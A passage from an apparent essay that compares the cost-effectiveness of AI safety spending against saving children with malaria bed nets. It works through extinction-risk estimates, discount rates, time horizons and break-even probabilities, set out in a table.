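Part of Shulman and Thornley's programme may also be better value than the average. AI safety takes up at most $10 billion of it. Under the strictest rule, this spending would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points to do as much good as spending the same money on saving children. If all the AI risk in Ord's estimate is risk of extinction, it comes to about 1.05 per cent per decade, and safety work would have to remove 4 per cent of it. On the superforecasters' average, the risk is 0.049 per cent per decade, and safety work would have to remove 83 per cent of it. Removing 4 per cent of the risk for $10 billion is at least plausible, but removing 83 per cent is very hard to believe.

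There is little evidence about what safety spending achieves. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes that $1 billion cuts the risk by about 1.3 in a million, enough to beat saving children only with the million-year horizon. A comment below it describes an earlier model in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years lower existential risk by one percentage point for £5 billion. That is roughly 1,500 in a million per $1 billion, enough to beat saving children under every rule. The commenter later thought the true cost should be at least 10 or 100 times higher. At 10 times the cost, safety research still passes under every rule, but at 100 times the risk reduction per $1 billion drops to 15 in a million, which passes only in the last two rows.

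The price of saving a child is much better known. Another comment on the same post gives $3,000 to more than $7,000 per life for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. At $7,000, the required cut falls from 16 to about 11 in a million for both the 1.5 per cent rate and the 100-year horizon, so Shulman and Thornley's higher figure would meet the requirement under both rules too. Assuming a constant price is also a simplification. At $5,000 each, $3 billion would save all 600,000 children, but the last of them would surely cost far more to reach.

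### If the danger is 10 or 30 years away

The table assumes that extinction would happen this year. If it would happen later, discounting at 3 per cent reduces the loss by 26 per cent over 10 years and by 59 per cent over 30, so the probability of extinction has to be higher for the expected loss to match this year's deaths from the disease.

| Whose years count, at 3% | This year | In 10 years | In 30 years |
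|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive when it happens | 1 in 10,900 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Only people already alive today | 1 in 10,900 | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 1,600 |
| All generations | 1 in 15,500 | 1 in 11,500 | 1 in 6,300 |

*Break-even probability of extinction in the year shown. Today's people have exactly 40 years left each.*

Delay matters most in the middle row, because people alive today will have lived most of their remaining years by 2056. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes the same point about spending that comes ten years later. The figure of 1 in 1,600 is too strict, since many of today's children will still have decades left in 2056. If half the population has 10 years left today and half has 70, the figure becomes 1 in 2,200. That is still above the specialists' 1 in 2,600 for the years after 2050, so on this view the disease outranks extinction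 even on their forecast.

Delay also increases the risk reduction that spending must achieve. If all generations are counted and the discount rate is 3 per cent, $1 billion has to cut the risk by 21 in a million if the danger is immediate, 29 in a million if it is 10 years away, and 53 in a million if it is 30 years away. At 0.1 per cent, a 30-year delay raises the requirement by only 3 per cent. If the disease will still be killing 600,000 children a year in 2056 and the comparison is with that year's deaths, the delay does not change the ranking at any discount rate, because discounting reduces both benefits equally.

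A short horizon can remove the risk from the calculation. A British appraisal of a regulation normally covers 10 years, so one that begins in 2026 ends in 2036, about a decade before the superforecasters' median date for AGI. If extinction would come in 2047, its burden in the appraisal is zero, and it would rank below the disease even if it were certain. With a 100-year horizon and no discounting, a catastrophe 30 years away still destroys 70 of the 100 years counted per person, and the break-even probability rises only from 1 in 20,500 to 1 in 14,400.
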